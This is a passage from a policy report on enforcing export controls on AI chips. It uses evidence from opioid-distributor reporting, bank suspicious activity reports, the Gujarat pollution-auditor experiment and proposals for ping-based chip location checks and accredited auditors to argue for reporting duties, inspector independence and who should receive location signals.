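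Nobody knows how many of the Colorado orders McKesson should have reported, but even one in 10,000 would have meant 160 reports. The 16 orders it reported fit the simple model of a seller's incentives, in which a seller gives up little by reporting once it has no more sales to lose.

McKesson paid a $150 million civil penalty in its second settlement, in 2017. Fortune (2017) described the company as a $192 billion wholesaler, so the penalty equaled about seven hours of revenue. The settlement's other terms probably had more effect. McKesson had to suspend sales of controlled substances from distribution centers in four states for several years, accept an independent monitor and pay preset penalties if it broke the compliance terms.

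Lawsuits by states and local governments led to far larger payments. In 2022, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen finalized a settlement of up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars their sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders. It also requires the three companies to send shipment data to an independent clearinghouse, so that a pharmacy cannot hide a large total by splitting its orders among them.

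The $13.25 million penalty led to a compliance program that McKesson did not fully carry out, while the larger settlements took some decisions away from the people who profited from the sales. It is harder to tell how much liability alone improved reporting, because the companies were also responding to a 2018 law that wrote the reporting duty into statute and ordered the DEA to build a central database.

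### Why the duty produced so few reports

The vague reporting standard was a problem alongside the small penalties. Many in the industry considered the term "suspicious orders" vague and impractical, Fortune reported, and each company set its own standard. The rules did not require a distributor to explain why it found an order suspicious. A distributor that wanted to report little could choose a high threshold and defend it as a reasonable reading of the term.

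The DEA also gave companies little reason to think that anyone read their reports. In August 2017, about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had a duty to report, but the agency's central database held reports from only eight, all of which had signed agreements with the DEA after earlier violations. The others were supposed to report to local field offices, but when the DOJ Office of the Inspector General asked several offices for those reports, staff could not find them. GAO learned that some offices kept theirs in accordion folders. The central database opened in 2008, but field staff could not use it until 2017, and one manager called it a "joke". Headquarters could not tell a distributor that reported to its field office from one that never reported.

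The DEA had the sales data, but much of it arrived late. Some companies filed monthly and others quarterly, so the agency often waited a full year for a complete set, and a problem that began in 2018 might not show up until 2019. The database also left out nine opioid compounds. The DEA did little routine analysis of the data it had. DEA officials told GAO about only one type of analysis that used a computer algorithm, which compared large drug purchases with the population of the area each quarter. They said they needed more staff, such as data scientists.

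Poor data only partly explains the DEA's inaction. The agency sets annual limits on how much of each opioid manufacturers may produce, so it knew that demand was soaring. Its 2013 limit for oxycodone was more than four times the 2002 level. From 2013 it rarely used its strongest tool, an order that immediately suspends a company's or doctor's registration. A former acting head of the DEA said the relationship between its investigators and lawyers had historically been "toxic". One agent said the lawyers had repeatedly misplaced his evidence against a doctor allegedly linked to several fatal overdoses. The lawyers' section chief said that a parallel investigation and problems with expert witnesses might also have delayed the case.

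The DOJ Office of the Inspector General notes that most major enforcement actions against manufacturers and distributors relied heavily on suspicious order reports or the lack of them. So the reporting duty helped the government punish companies afterwards, even though it produced few warnings at the time.

### What banks report

Banks send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. They must report any cash transaction above $10,000, which requires no judgment. Because money launderers split large deposits into smaller ones to avoid this rule, banks have also filed suspicious activity reports since 1996, which cover whatever a bank considers suspicious. Regulators deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn exactly what to avoid. Vague rules gave drug distributors an excuse to report little, but vagueness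 leads banks to report more, because a bank can never be sure it was right not to report a transaction.

Reporting suspicious activity places little burden on a bank. Filing a report does not oblige it to close the account, and federal law protects it from customer lawsuits over the report. It generally has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. FinCEN once estimated that a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours.

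A bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, which clarified what banks may still discuss. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that the ban covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. A bank can ask a customer where money came from, or say that it has restricted an account because of suspected fraud.

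Banks, casinos, brokers, money transmitters and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day, on top of 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for 2025 and attributes 2.19 million of them to banks, savings associations and credit unions.

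Investigators use these reports mostly to look up people they already suspect. In fiscal 2025, the tax agency's criminal investigators had at least one bank report or similar filing about the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with such a filing. An archive like this is valuable in a fraud case, which may take years to build, but it would help less in stopping a shipment of chips that leaves Malaysia next week.

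The system also harms innocent people. A bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, for money laundering. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the American regime as expansive and expensive, and note that it can affect people's access to financial services.

### The crying-wolf model

Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, gave the first formal account of how such a system can produce too many reports. His model follows a single transfer, which may or may not be money laundering:

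1. The bank decides whether to monitor the transfer, at a cost of m. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, that is correct with probability r.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a cost of c. The report cannot convey how suspicious the transfer looks.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine, F. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

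Suppose the bank has monitored a transfer and received a low signal. Let b be the small remaining chance that the transfer is laundering, and i the chance that the government uncovers laundering that nobody has reported. Silence then has an expected cost of b × i × F, while a report costs c. The bank will report even this unsuspicious transfer if

F > c / (b × i).

The fine can also be too low. If a is the share of transfers that are laundering and p is the share that give a high signal, monitoring is worth the bank's while only if

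F ≥ (p × c + m) / (a × r × i).

Between these two limits, the bank monitors transfers and reports only those with a high signal. Above the upper limit, it reports every transfer, so the government learns nothing from a report.

The following numbers are invented but obey Takáts's equations. One transfer in 100 is laundering, the signal is right 90 percent of the time, monitoring and reporting each cost $100, and the government uncovers 1 percent of unreported laundering. About 11 percent of transfers then give a high signal. One in 12 of those is laundering, compared with one in 892 of the rest. If the government balances the cost of investigating against the benefit, as Takáts assumes, it uncovers about 74 percent of the laundering among reported transfers. The size of the fine then determines how much laundering it can prosecute:

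| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Neither monitors nor reports | 9 percent |
| $1.2 million to $8.9 million | Monitors, and reports high signals | 67 percent |
| Above $8.9 million | Monitors, and reports everything | 9 percent |

With a very high fine, the government thus catches no more laundering than with almost no fine. In both cases it has no guide to which transfers deserve attention, so it spreads its investigators thinly. The high fine is worse because the bank also spends money on monitoring and on reports that help nobody.

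Takáts proposes lowering the fine or charging banks a fee for each report. If a fee raised the cost of a report from $100 to $200, the upper limit would double to $17.8 million, while the lower limit would rise only to about $1.4 million. He also concludes, less intuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm rises, the government investigates more, so a bank that misses a report is more likely to be caught, and the same fine gives it a stronger incentive to report.

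### How well the evidence fits

American data from the decade after suspicious activity reports began largely fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

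Takáts says only that these figures are consistent with his model. They cannot show that excessive reporting caused the fall in prosecutions, because the September 11, 2001 attacks changed investigators' priorities in the same period. The argument also assumes that the amount of laundering, which is hard to measure, stayed roughly constant.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) offers a better test of how pressure affects reporting. It compares changes in reporting at Italian banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure helps until fines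 pass the upper limit. It suggests that regulators can push banks harder without necessarily getting worse reports, at least when the pressure comes from inspections.

Fear of useless reports nevertheless led both the United States and Europe to move away from fixed rules and let banks concentrate on higher risks, according to *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022). In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed going further. Related proposals from the banking regulators would reserve enforcement for "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

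### Where a chipmaker would stand

A chipmaker's incentive to report would depend on what it had to report. Reporting a large customer for suspected diversion could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, so it would be tempted to stay silent, as McKesson was. Reporting a chip that has stopped responding would take a few minutes of staff time, so a chipmaker that feared a fine would over-report, as banks do, and file a report for every broken chip. If the same duty and penalty covered both cases, BIS could receive thousands of reports about hardware faults and none about large customers suspected of diversion.

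The risk of too many reports is smaller for chips than for banks. In every million chips, about 4,500 would stop signaling each year through ordinary faults, roughly a thousandth of the annual number of suspicious activity reports. The small number of chipmakers offers less protection, because each could still have many things to report. The ten largest filers produced about 45 percent of suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, or more than 200,000 each on average, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

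Chips are also easier to trace than money or pills. Dollars are interchangeable, and patients swallow pills within weeks. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, carries its own cryptographic key and runs for years, so a chipmaker that misses a diversion can still find the chip months later. But BIS cannot inspect a data center in Malaysia as easily as the DEA can inspect a pharmacy in Colorado. The DEA also requires everyone who handles opioids before they reach the patient to register with it, while BIS has no such rule for everyone who holds a chip.

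### Triggers and penalties

Chip companies could have two kinds of reporting duty, as banks do. A fixed trigger, such as a signed reply from a country where the chip is not allowed, would leave a company no room to argue about what counts as suspicious. But smugglers would learn to avoid any fixed trigger, just as launderers split their deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. Companies should therefore also have to report suspicious behavior that no rule anticipated, such as a customer buying far more chips than its data center can power.

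These two triggers call for different penalties. The problem Takáts describes arises because a bank's signal is imprecise and nobody can check it afterwards. A signed reply is much more precise, and BIS can ask for the record. If the signal in the example above were right 99 percent of the time instead of 90, the fine could rise to at least $98 million before the bank began to report everything. Congress could therefore set severe penalties for concealing a clear location signal without much risk of useless reports, but lighter fines would be safer for missed suspicions.

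The proposal to overlook banks' isolated failures to report would need adapting for chipmakers, because one unreported customer might hold tens of thousands of chips. A reporting fee would be a mistake for chipmakers, since they already pay heavily for reporting by losing the customer. Reporting silent chips as monthly totals would keep those reports manageable without a fee.

McKesson's two settlements also show that a company may learn little from a modest fine. Similarly, in August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, more than eight times what the firm had paid for earlier violations, according to Morrison Foerster. The threat of suspending part of a company's business may work better. BIS could hardly stop all of Nvidia's exports, but it could suspend exports through one server maker or to one region, much as the DEA stopped McKesson's opioid sales from particular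 distribution centers.

### Deadlines and protection

Banks have 30 days to file a report, which would be far too long when a chip replies from near Shanghai, since more chips may soon follow. The opioid rule is a better model because the distributor must hold the order as well as report it. A chipmaker could likewise stop deliveries to a customer until someone explained the signal. This would protect against further diversion even if BIS took weeks to read the report.

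Chipmakers need protection from lawsuits as much as banks do, since a neocloud that lost its supply after a mistaken report could claim enormous damages. The protection should cover the act of reporting but not the chipmaker's own earlier violations, or companies could escape punishment by reporting diversion they had helped to cause. As a further incentive, Takáts suggests exempting banks with a good reporting record from fines for a period. A chipmaker should get such an exemption only if BIS has checked that its record is good, because a chipmaker that reports nothing can also appear to have a good record.

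The banks' confidentiality rule would suit chips too. To rule out a fault, a chipmaker must be able to ask a neocloud to show it a missing server, and it could do so without revealing that it had told BIS. Teter told Megaspeed's lawyer that he had spoken to BIS, which would probably have broken an equivalent rule if Nvidia had filed a report.

Banks may also share information about suspected money launderers with one another, under a program that began with the USA PATRIOT Act. More than 7,200 institutions are registered. In fiscal 2025, more than 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned the program, according to FinCEN. A similar program for chips would let Nvidia tell server makers why it had blocked a customer.

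The DEA gives distributors an online tool that shows how much of certain drugs a pharmacy has bought from other suppliers in the past six months. A similar tool for AI chips would help a server maker notice a buyer who splits orders among several sellers. But distributors complained to GAO that they could look up only one pharmacy at a time and that each company got a single login. Server makers have far fewer buyers to check, so even a tool with these limits would be more useful to them than it was to distributors.

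### Quality control and the recipient

The DEA requires distributors to give a reason for each report in its newer database, and chip reporting rules could easily copy this. A report on a chip should include the signed reply, how long the reply took, the authorized location and any explanation the customer gave. One assumption behind Takáts's result, that a report cannot convey how suspicious something is, would then no longer hold. BIS could also sort the reports by strength of evidence.

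BIS would also need a way to notice when reports are missing. In Colorado, 16 reports from 1.6 million orders should have prompted questions long before 2013, but the DEA would have had to compare the two numbers. BIS would need to compare each chip company's reports with its deliveries and ask why a company with many customers in high-risk countries has never reported any of them. The comparison would not prove that a company had hidden anything, but BIS could use it to decide whose closed cases to examine first.

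A reporting duty for chipmakers would not work if BIS handled reports the way the DEA did, by filing them in folders around the country. Even a well-staffed bureau could not use reports stored that way, and BIS may not have enough staff. All reports should go into one database that investigators can search from the first day, and a named official should have to respond to the most serious ones by a deadline.

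An independent monitor, like the one in McKesson's 2017 settlement, could examine reasoning that no database captures, such as why an employee accepted a customer's explanation. But the settlement required McKesson to hire the monitor itself, and a monitor who hopes for more work from the company has a reason to be lenient.

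## What a field experiment in Gujarat shows about who pays the inspector

Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had long hired their own pollution auditors, much as McKesson hired its own monitor. In 2009, the state's pollution regulator let a research team change the auditors' terms at about half of the factories in two regions. The team picked those factories at random, so the experiment is better evidence of what the new terms did than any comparison of drug distributors with banks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

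### How factories bought their audits

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because state inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator.

The regulator considered the audit reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review, even though the rules for auditors were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly $800. The low prices suggest that the regulator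 was right about the reports and that many auditors were skipping measurements and inventing the results.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 had a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
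- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

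Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there did not expect these checks, and the regulator never saw the results, so the readings show how honestly auditors reported under the old system.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Auditing under the old system was not very honest. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and droplets in a plant's smoke, but 59 percent of the repeat readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, presumably because a reading there attracts less attention than a much lower one.

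| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29 percent | 5 percent |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though the particulate readings still clustered suspiciously. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new terms than under the old ones, so the reform didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

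About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. This result is less certain than the one on honesty. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

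Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

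Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or accuracy pay. Testing each part separately would have taken more plants than the two regions had. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing them. If readings were checked but auditors weren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still win them business from plants.

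The bonuses for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new system, which gives some evidence of their effect. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But the researchers didn't randomize the timing, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 could have contributed.

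An Italian reform comes closer to testing random assignment alone. In 2011, Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' finances and began assigning auditors at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns as the reform reached them at different times and found lasting improvements in budget surpluses and debt repayment. The gains were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. They were also larger where auditors were more expert, so choosing an inspector purely for independence may reduce the benefit.

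Gujarat made random assignment permanent in 2015, and software now matches auditors with plants. According to J-PAL, the plants pay a fixed fee for their audits. The experiment did not test this arrangement, but the same logic applies, because a plant that cannot choose its auditor or change the fee has little to offer in return for a favorable report.

### Auditors in other industries

A weaker version of the same pattern appears in the factories that supply global brands. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. Audit teams also reported 4 percent fewer violations when at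 least one member had inspected the factory before.

These figures compare audits of the same factory, so they do not simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. But nobody measured the true number of violations or assigned payment at random. A factory might have paid in years when its conditions were better, although the auditing company's staff said that brands usually decided who paid and did not base the decision on a factory's record.

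The effect of payment is far smaller than the change in Gujarat. One possible reason is that brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, and the factories could seldom shop for a lenient auditor. Every audit was also done by a single company with a reputation to protect. If this explanation is right, who chooses the inspector matters more than who pays him, though a modest bias remains even when the inspected company pays without choosing.

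Auditors of carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their emissions, have a similar conflict of interest. A University of Pennsylvania Law School paper criticized these auditors after examining 95 projects that had overstated their credits. Verra, the registry that had certified the projects, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers chose those 95, out of 2,485, because they already knew of the overstatement. The objection is fair. The sample shows that auditors approved some projects with overstated credits, but not how often this happens.

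### What carries over to chips

A company whose chips are under suspicion should not choose who counts them. Megaspeed hired the law firm that is counting its chips. The firm may do an excellent job, but because Megaspeed chose it, outsiders cannot tell whether the count is honest or lenient. The same problem would arise if the Chip Security Act let data centers without internet connections choose the auditors whose visits replace location checks.

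Having the chipmaker pay the inspector solves only part of the problem. A clothing brand that pays to inspect a supplier wants to learn of violations before journalists do. A chipmaker that sends staff to inspect a neocloud partly shares this motive, but it also profits from selling the neocloud more chips, so both companies could be pleased with an inspector who finds nothing.

Chip companies could still fund the inspections by paying fixed fees into a pool, and BIS or another body without a stake in the sales could assign the inspectors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI systems, favors this kind of arrangement, in which a regulator chooses the auditor or a central fund pays.

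Even then, the inspected party may find another way to pay. In 2016, China's central government took about 1,500 air monitoring stations away from local governments and gave them to six private firms. According to Yang's (2026) *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, Raymond Fisman, Yongxiang Wang and Naide Ye found that cities then steered other contracts to whichever firm ran their station. After a city signed such a contract, the station's pollution readings fell but satellite measurements did not. The researchers estimate that this undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvements in the affected cities. Yang doubts the case is so clear, because a city could have innocent reasons to hire a firm it already dealt with, and the satellite data is too coarse to show whether polluters had moved a few kilometers from the station.

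A neocloud could win over a chip inspector in the same way, by hiring the inspector's firm for consulting or security work, so rules for chip inspectors should cover all business between the two companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI developers, recommends limits on auditors' other services, public registers of conflicts of interest, and a waiting period before auditors can take jobs with companies they audited.

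BIS could also easily check inspectors' reports for the kind of clustering seen in Gujarat. If a rule allowed 1 percent of a site's chips to be missing, dishonest inspectors would probably report 0.8 or 0.9 percent at many sites. One such report would not be evidence of dishonesty, but if an inspector filed many, BIS could recheck that inspector's work first.

### Where chips are different

An inspector has much less room to bias the result when a chip sends a cryptographic reply, because its signature is either valid or not and the inspector can't change which. By contrast, Giles, a co-author of the carbon offset paper, told Mongabay that she counted over 100 judgments by auditors in a single audit (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025).

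Taking people out of the measurement can make a large difference. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of one kind of particulate pollution in China rose by 35 percent as soon as cities automated their monitors. But people can still falsify a machine's readings by tampering with its surroundings. In the city of Linfen, people blocked the monitors' air inlets and sprayed water on their sensors, which lowered the readings by 30 to 50 percent, according to Yang. Police detained 16 people, including officials and staff of the private operator.

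A smuggler gains less from tampering with a chip's surroundings, because he can delay or stop its reply but cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. Independent inspectors are most useful for checking chips that don't reply, and paying them to inspect thousands that have already replied would waste money.

Independence also does little to help an inspector detect deception. Gujarat's auditors mostly knew how to get the right answer but had little reason to report it. Even an honest inspector can be fooled, as prosecutors say happened with the dummy servers in the Supermicro case. Inspectors need equipment and training as well as the right incentives. Short and colleagues found that auditing teams with more training reported more violations, about one extra for every seven courses their best-trained member had taken.

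Timing also matters more for chips than for factories. A repeat reading ten days later works for a factory because its chimney is still there. In ten days, a smuggler could ship out real servers borrowed for the first inspection, or bring missing ones back. A second inspector should arrive within a day or so, or record signed replies from the same machines.

The small number of sites also weakens random checks. A Gujarat team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 audits and each had a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one repeat visit was about 96 percent. Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight operators about Megaspeed's chips. If one of eight such reports were false, repeat visits at the same one-in-five rate would miss it 80 percent of the time.

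For chips, it would be better to recheck every high-risk site. A thousand GB300s are worth about $45 million, so a second visit costing $50,000 (an invented figure) would add only about 0.1 percent to their price.

BIS could also test inspectors with planted errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. BIS could add ten serial numbers to the inspector's list for chips that never went to the site. If the inspector reported finding every chip on the list, BIS would know the report was false. This would catch lazy inspectors better than colluding ones, since a dishonest operator could check the list against its delivery records and tell the inspector which entries were false.

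Many of the sites are also abroad. An inspector may need the host government's permission to enter, and a country might admit only local firms. If only two or three firms qualify, a neocloud can build relationships with all of them before it knows which one will inspect it, so random assignment is much less effective. BIS would have to train more inspectors or bring them in from other countries.

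Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity, which BIS cannot do to a data center in Malaysia. BIS can block future chip shipments, but that doesn't hurt a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment, even if the inspector reports truthfully.

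## Sending location signals to the government or an independent operator

A location signal is easy to copy, so it can go to others besides the company that sold the chip. Enrolled Nvidia chips currently send their signals to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays, among other data, to assess whether a chip is at an authorized location. Nvidia therefore seems to run a form of ping-based verification itself, although its manuals do not describe one. The signals could instead go to BIS, an independent operator, or both the chipmaker and BIS.

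### CSET's centralized system

The main proposal for an independent operator comes from Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET. They looked for verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable ways to locate chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only ping-based verification and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailed-in chips, inventory software and satellite positioning failed the security criterion. The location labels that customers type into Fleet Intelligence would probably fail it too.

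CSET recommends a centralized ping-based system, with a small number of physical inspections to follow up its leads. A single body would know where every chip is supposed to be, check that it is there and report it if it is not, even after several resales. Without such a body, companies can lose track of a chip each time it is resold, and each can say that someone else was responsible for reporting it.

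BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could keep the list of intended locations. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. But if Nvidia kept the list, an Nvidia employee could clear an alert by marking the missing chip as scrapped, even if another company ran the servers. Dating every change to the list and keeping the old entries would at least leave evidence of this.

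A chip registry would be easier to start than to keep current. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories that made chips at advanced process nodes in 2023. Those factories could supply the first entries, but later entries would have to come from thousands of buyers and resellers.

CSET would let each responsible company begin with its own method instead of imposing the central system at once. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that had worked best or leave the choice open. This is sensible because nobody has run the technology on this scale against determined smugglers. But chipmakers could keep checking their own customers during the trial, and those who liked that arrangement would have a reason to prolong the trial. BIS should therefore set an end date before it begins.

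CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". An early estimate, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats, was under $1 million over several years for "several dozen" servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top of that range is only $12.50 per chip each year when spread over a million chips.

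The CSET researchers say the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One is precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru face each other across a strait about a kilometer wide, so the check could not reliably show which country a chip there was in. Feldgoise also calls the amount of smuggling that location checks would deter "unknowable". CSET argues for them on the grounds that they would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs.

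### Accredited export auditors

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Onni Aarne and Grunewald, proposes another kind of outsider, a private audit firm accredited by BIS that importers of certain goods would have to hire. BIS would approve the firm's audit plan and could penalize the firm for not following it. For AI chips, the auditor would mainly visit data centers at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. It would report evidence of a violation to BIS.

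They estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 a chip. That is about $3,000 an inspection, which seems low if the inspector has to fly in. But even at ten times that cost, the inspections would add about 0.05 percent to the price of the chips.

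The 95 percent figure is less reassuring for small sites. A randomly chosen chip is likely to be in a large data center, which auditors would visit often, but a smuggler can choose a small one. The shipments Kondi traced averaged only about nine chips.

Letting importers hire their auditors would also repeat the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The threat of a BIS penalty helps only if BIS discovers that a report is false. It would be safer for BIS to assign each importer an auditor from the accredited list. Aarne and Grunewald also list manufacturers as potential auditors, so BIS would need to bar a chipmaker from auditing its own products.

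BIS could make an audit a condition of a license, or exempt audited exports from needing a license. The exemption has become more attractive since November 2026, when BIS began requiring licenses for Malaysia and four other countries. It would spare an honest neocloud the work of applying and BIS the work of reading the application. But a shell company might use it to import one shipment and disappear before an auditor arrived. BIS could limit the exemption to buyers that had already passed several audits.

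### Dividing the work

Avellar and Grunewald combine location checks, inspections and customer reviews in one plan, which leans heavily on companies. Their main assignments are:

| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Add location checks to chips and set up the landmark servers | Chipmakers |
| Start a ping when BIS requests one | Exporters or end users |
| Keep a registry of serial numbers and owners | BIS |
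| Inspect sites in person or by video | BIS or accredited auditors |
| Choose chips at random for return | BIS or accredited auditors |
| Investigate who owns a high-risk customer | Exporters or accredited auditors |
| Review high-risk customer files | BIS |

The plan gives BIS a list of chips to check against, but the location signals would still go to servers the chipmaker set up. The plan also lets the end user start the ping. A dishonest neocloud could ping the chips it still had and blame a network fault for the missing pings from the rest. An operator that pinged the chips itself, at times it chose, would make this harder.

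Under the plan's return requests, BIS would name a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a US embassy or similar office. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, whereas CSET rejects mailed-in chips as insecure. CSET's objection has some force, because a smuggler could put the requested serial number on a different chip. Embassy staff could detect the swap by powering up the chip and having it sign a cryptographic challenge. They would have more trouble proving that the chip had not been flown in from China for the check.

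Inspectors need to guard against impostors as well as fake servers. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company submit its representatives' credentials in advance so inspectors can check them on arrival.

### One signal, four recipients

Suppose a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur stops responding to the server there and then responds to a server in Taipei within 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,200 kilometers of Taipei, and Kuala Lumpur is about 3,200 kilometers away, so it must have moved. The possible area includes Shanghai and Hong Kong, but also all of Taiwan, where the neocloud might have sent a broken server for repair.

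Another measurement, from a server in Seoul, might help. A reply within 9 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,350 kilometers of Seoul and rule out Taipei, which is nearly 1,500 kilometers away. A slower reply would leave both explanations open, and someone would then have to find the repair record or establish that there was none.

Nvidia is best placed to interpret the signal because it may already have the repair claim or can ask the server maker for it. If only Nvidia receives the signal, a false alarm takes a few phone calls to resolve, but any employee who handles the alert can close it without telling anyone. Under the process the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes, companies would notify the government only after "confirming a diversion", so a company that did not want to report could spend months confirming one.

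Sending the signal only to BIS would prevent Nvidia from suppressing it, though an official could give it a low priority or drop it to protect a diplomatic deal. BIS would also be more likely to mistake the repair for smuggling, because it has no warranty records. The innocent neocloud would bear most of the cost of that mistake. If officials held up 1,000 new chips for a week and the neocloud could have rented out each one for a hypothetical $3 an hour, it would lose about $500,000. If the chip really was in Shanghai, Nvidia might unknowingly ship the smuggler more chips while BIS investigated.

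An independent operator has no chip sales to protect. It can check the chip's signature without learning Nvidia's secrets, because the private key never leaves the chip. It would still depend on Nvidia for the certificates that identify genuine chips and for firmware that answers its challenges. To avoid mistaking a repair for diversion, it would need a legal right to see the repair record within a day or two. Any delay would cost the neocloud money, which it might try to recover from the operator. The operator could still conceal a genuine warning, or BIS could ignore it.

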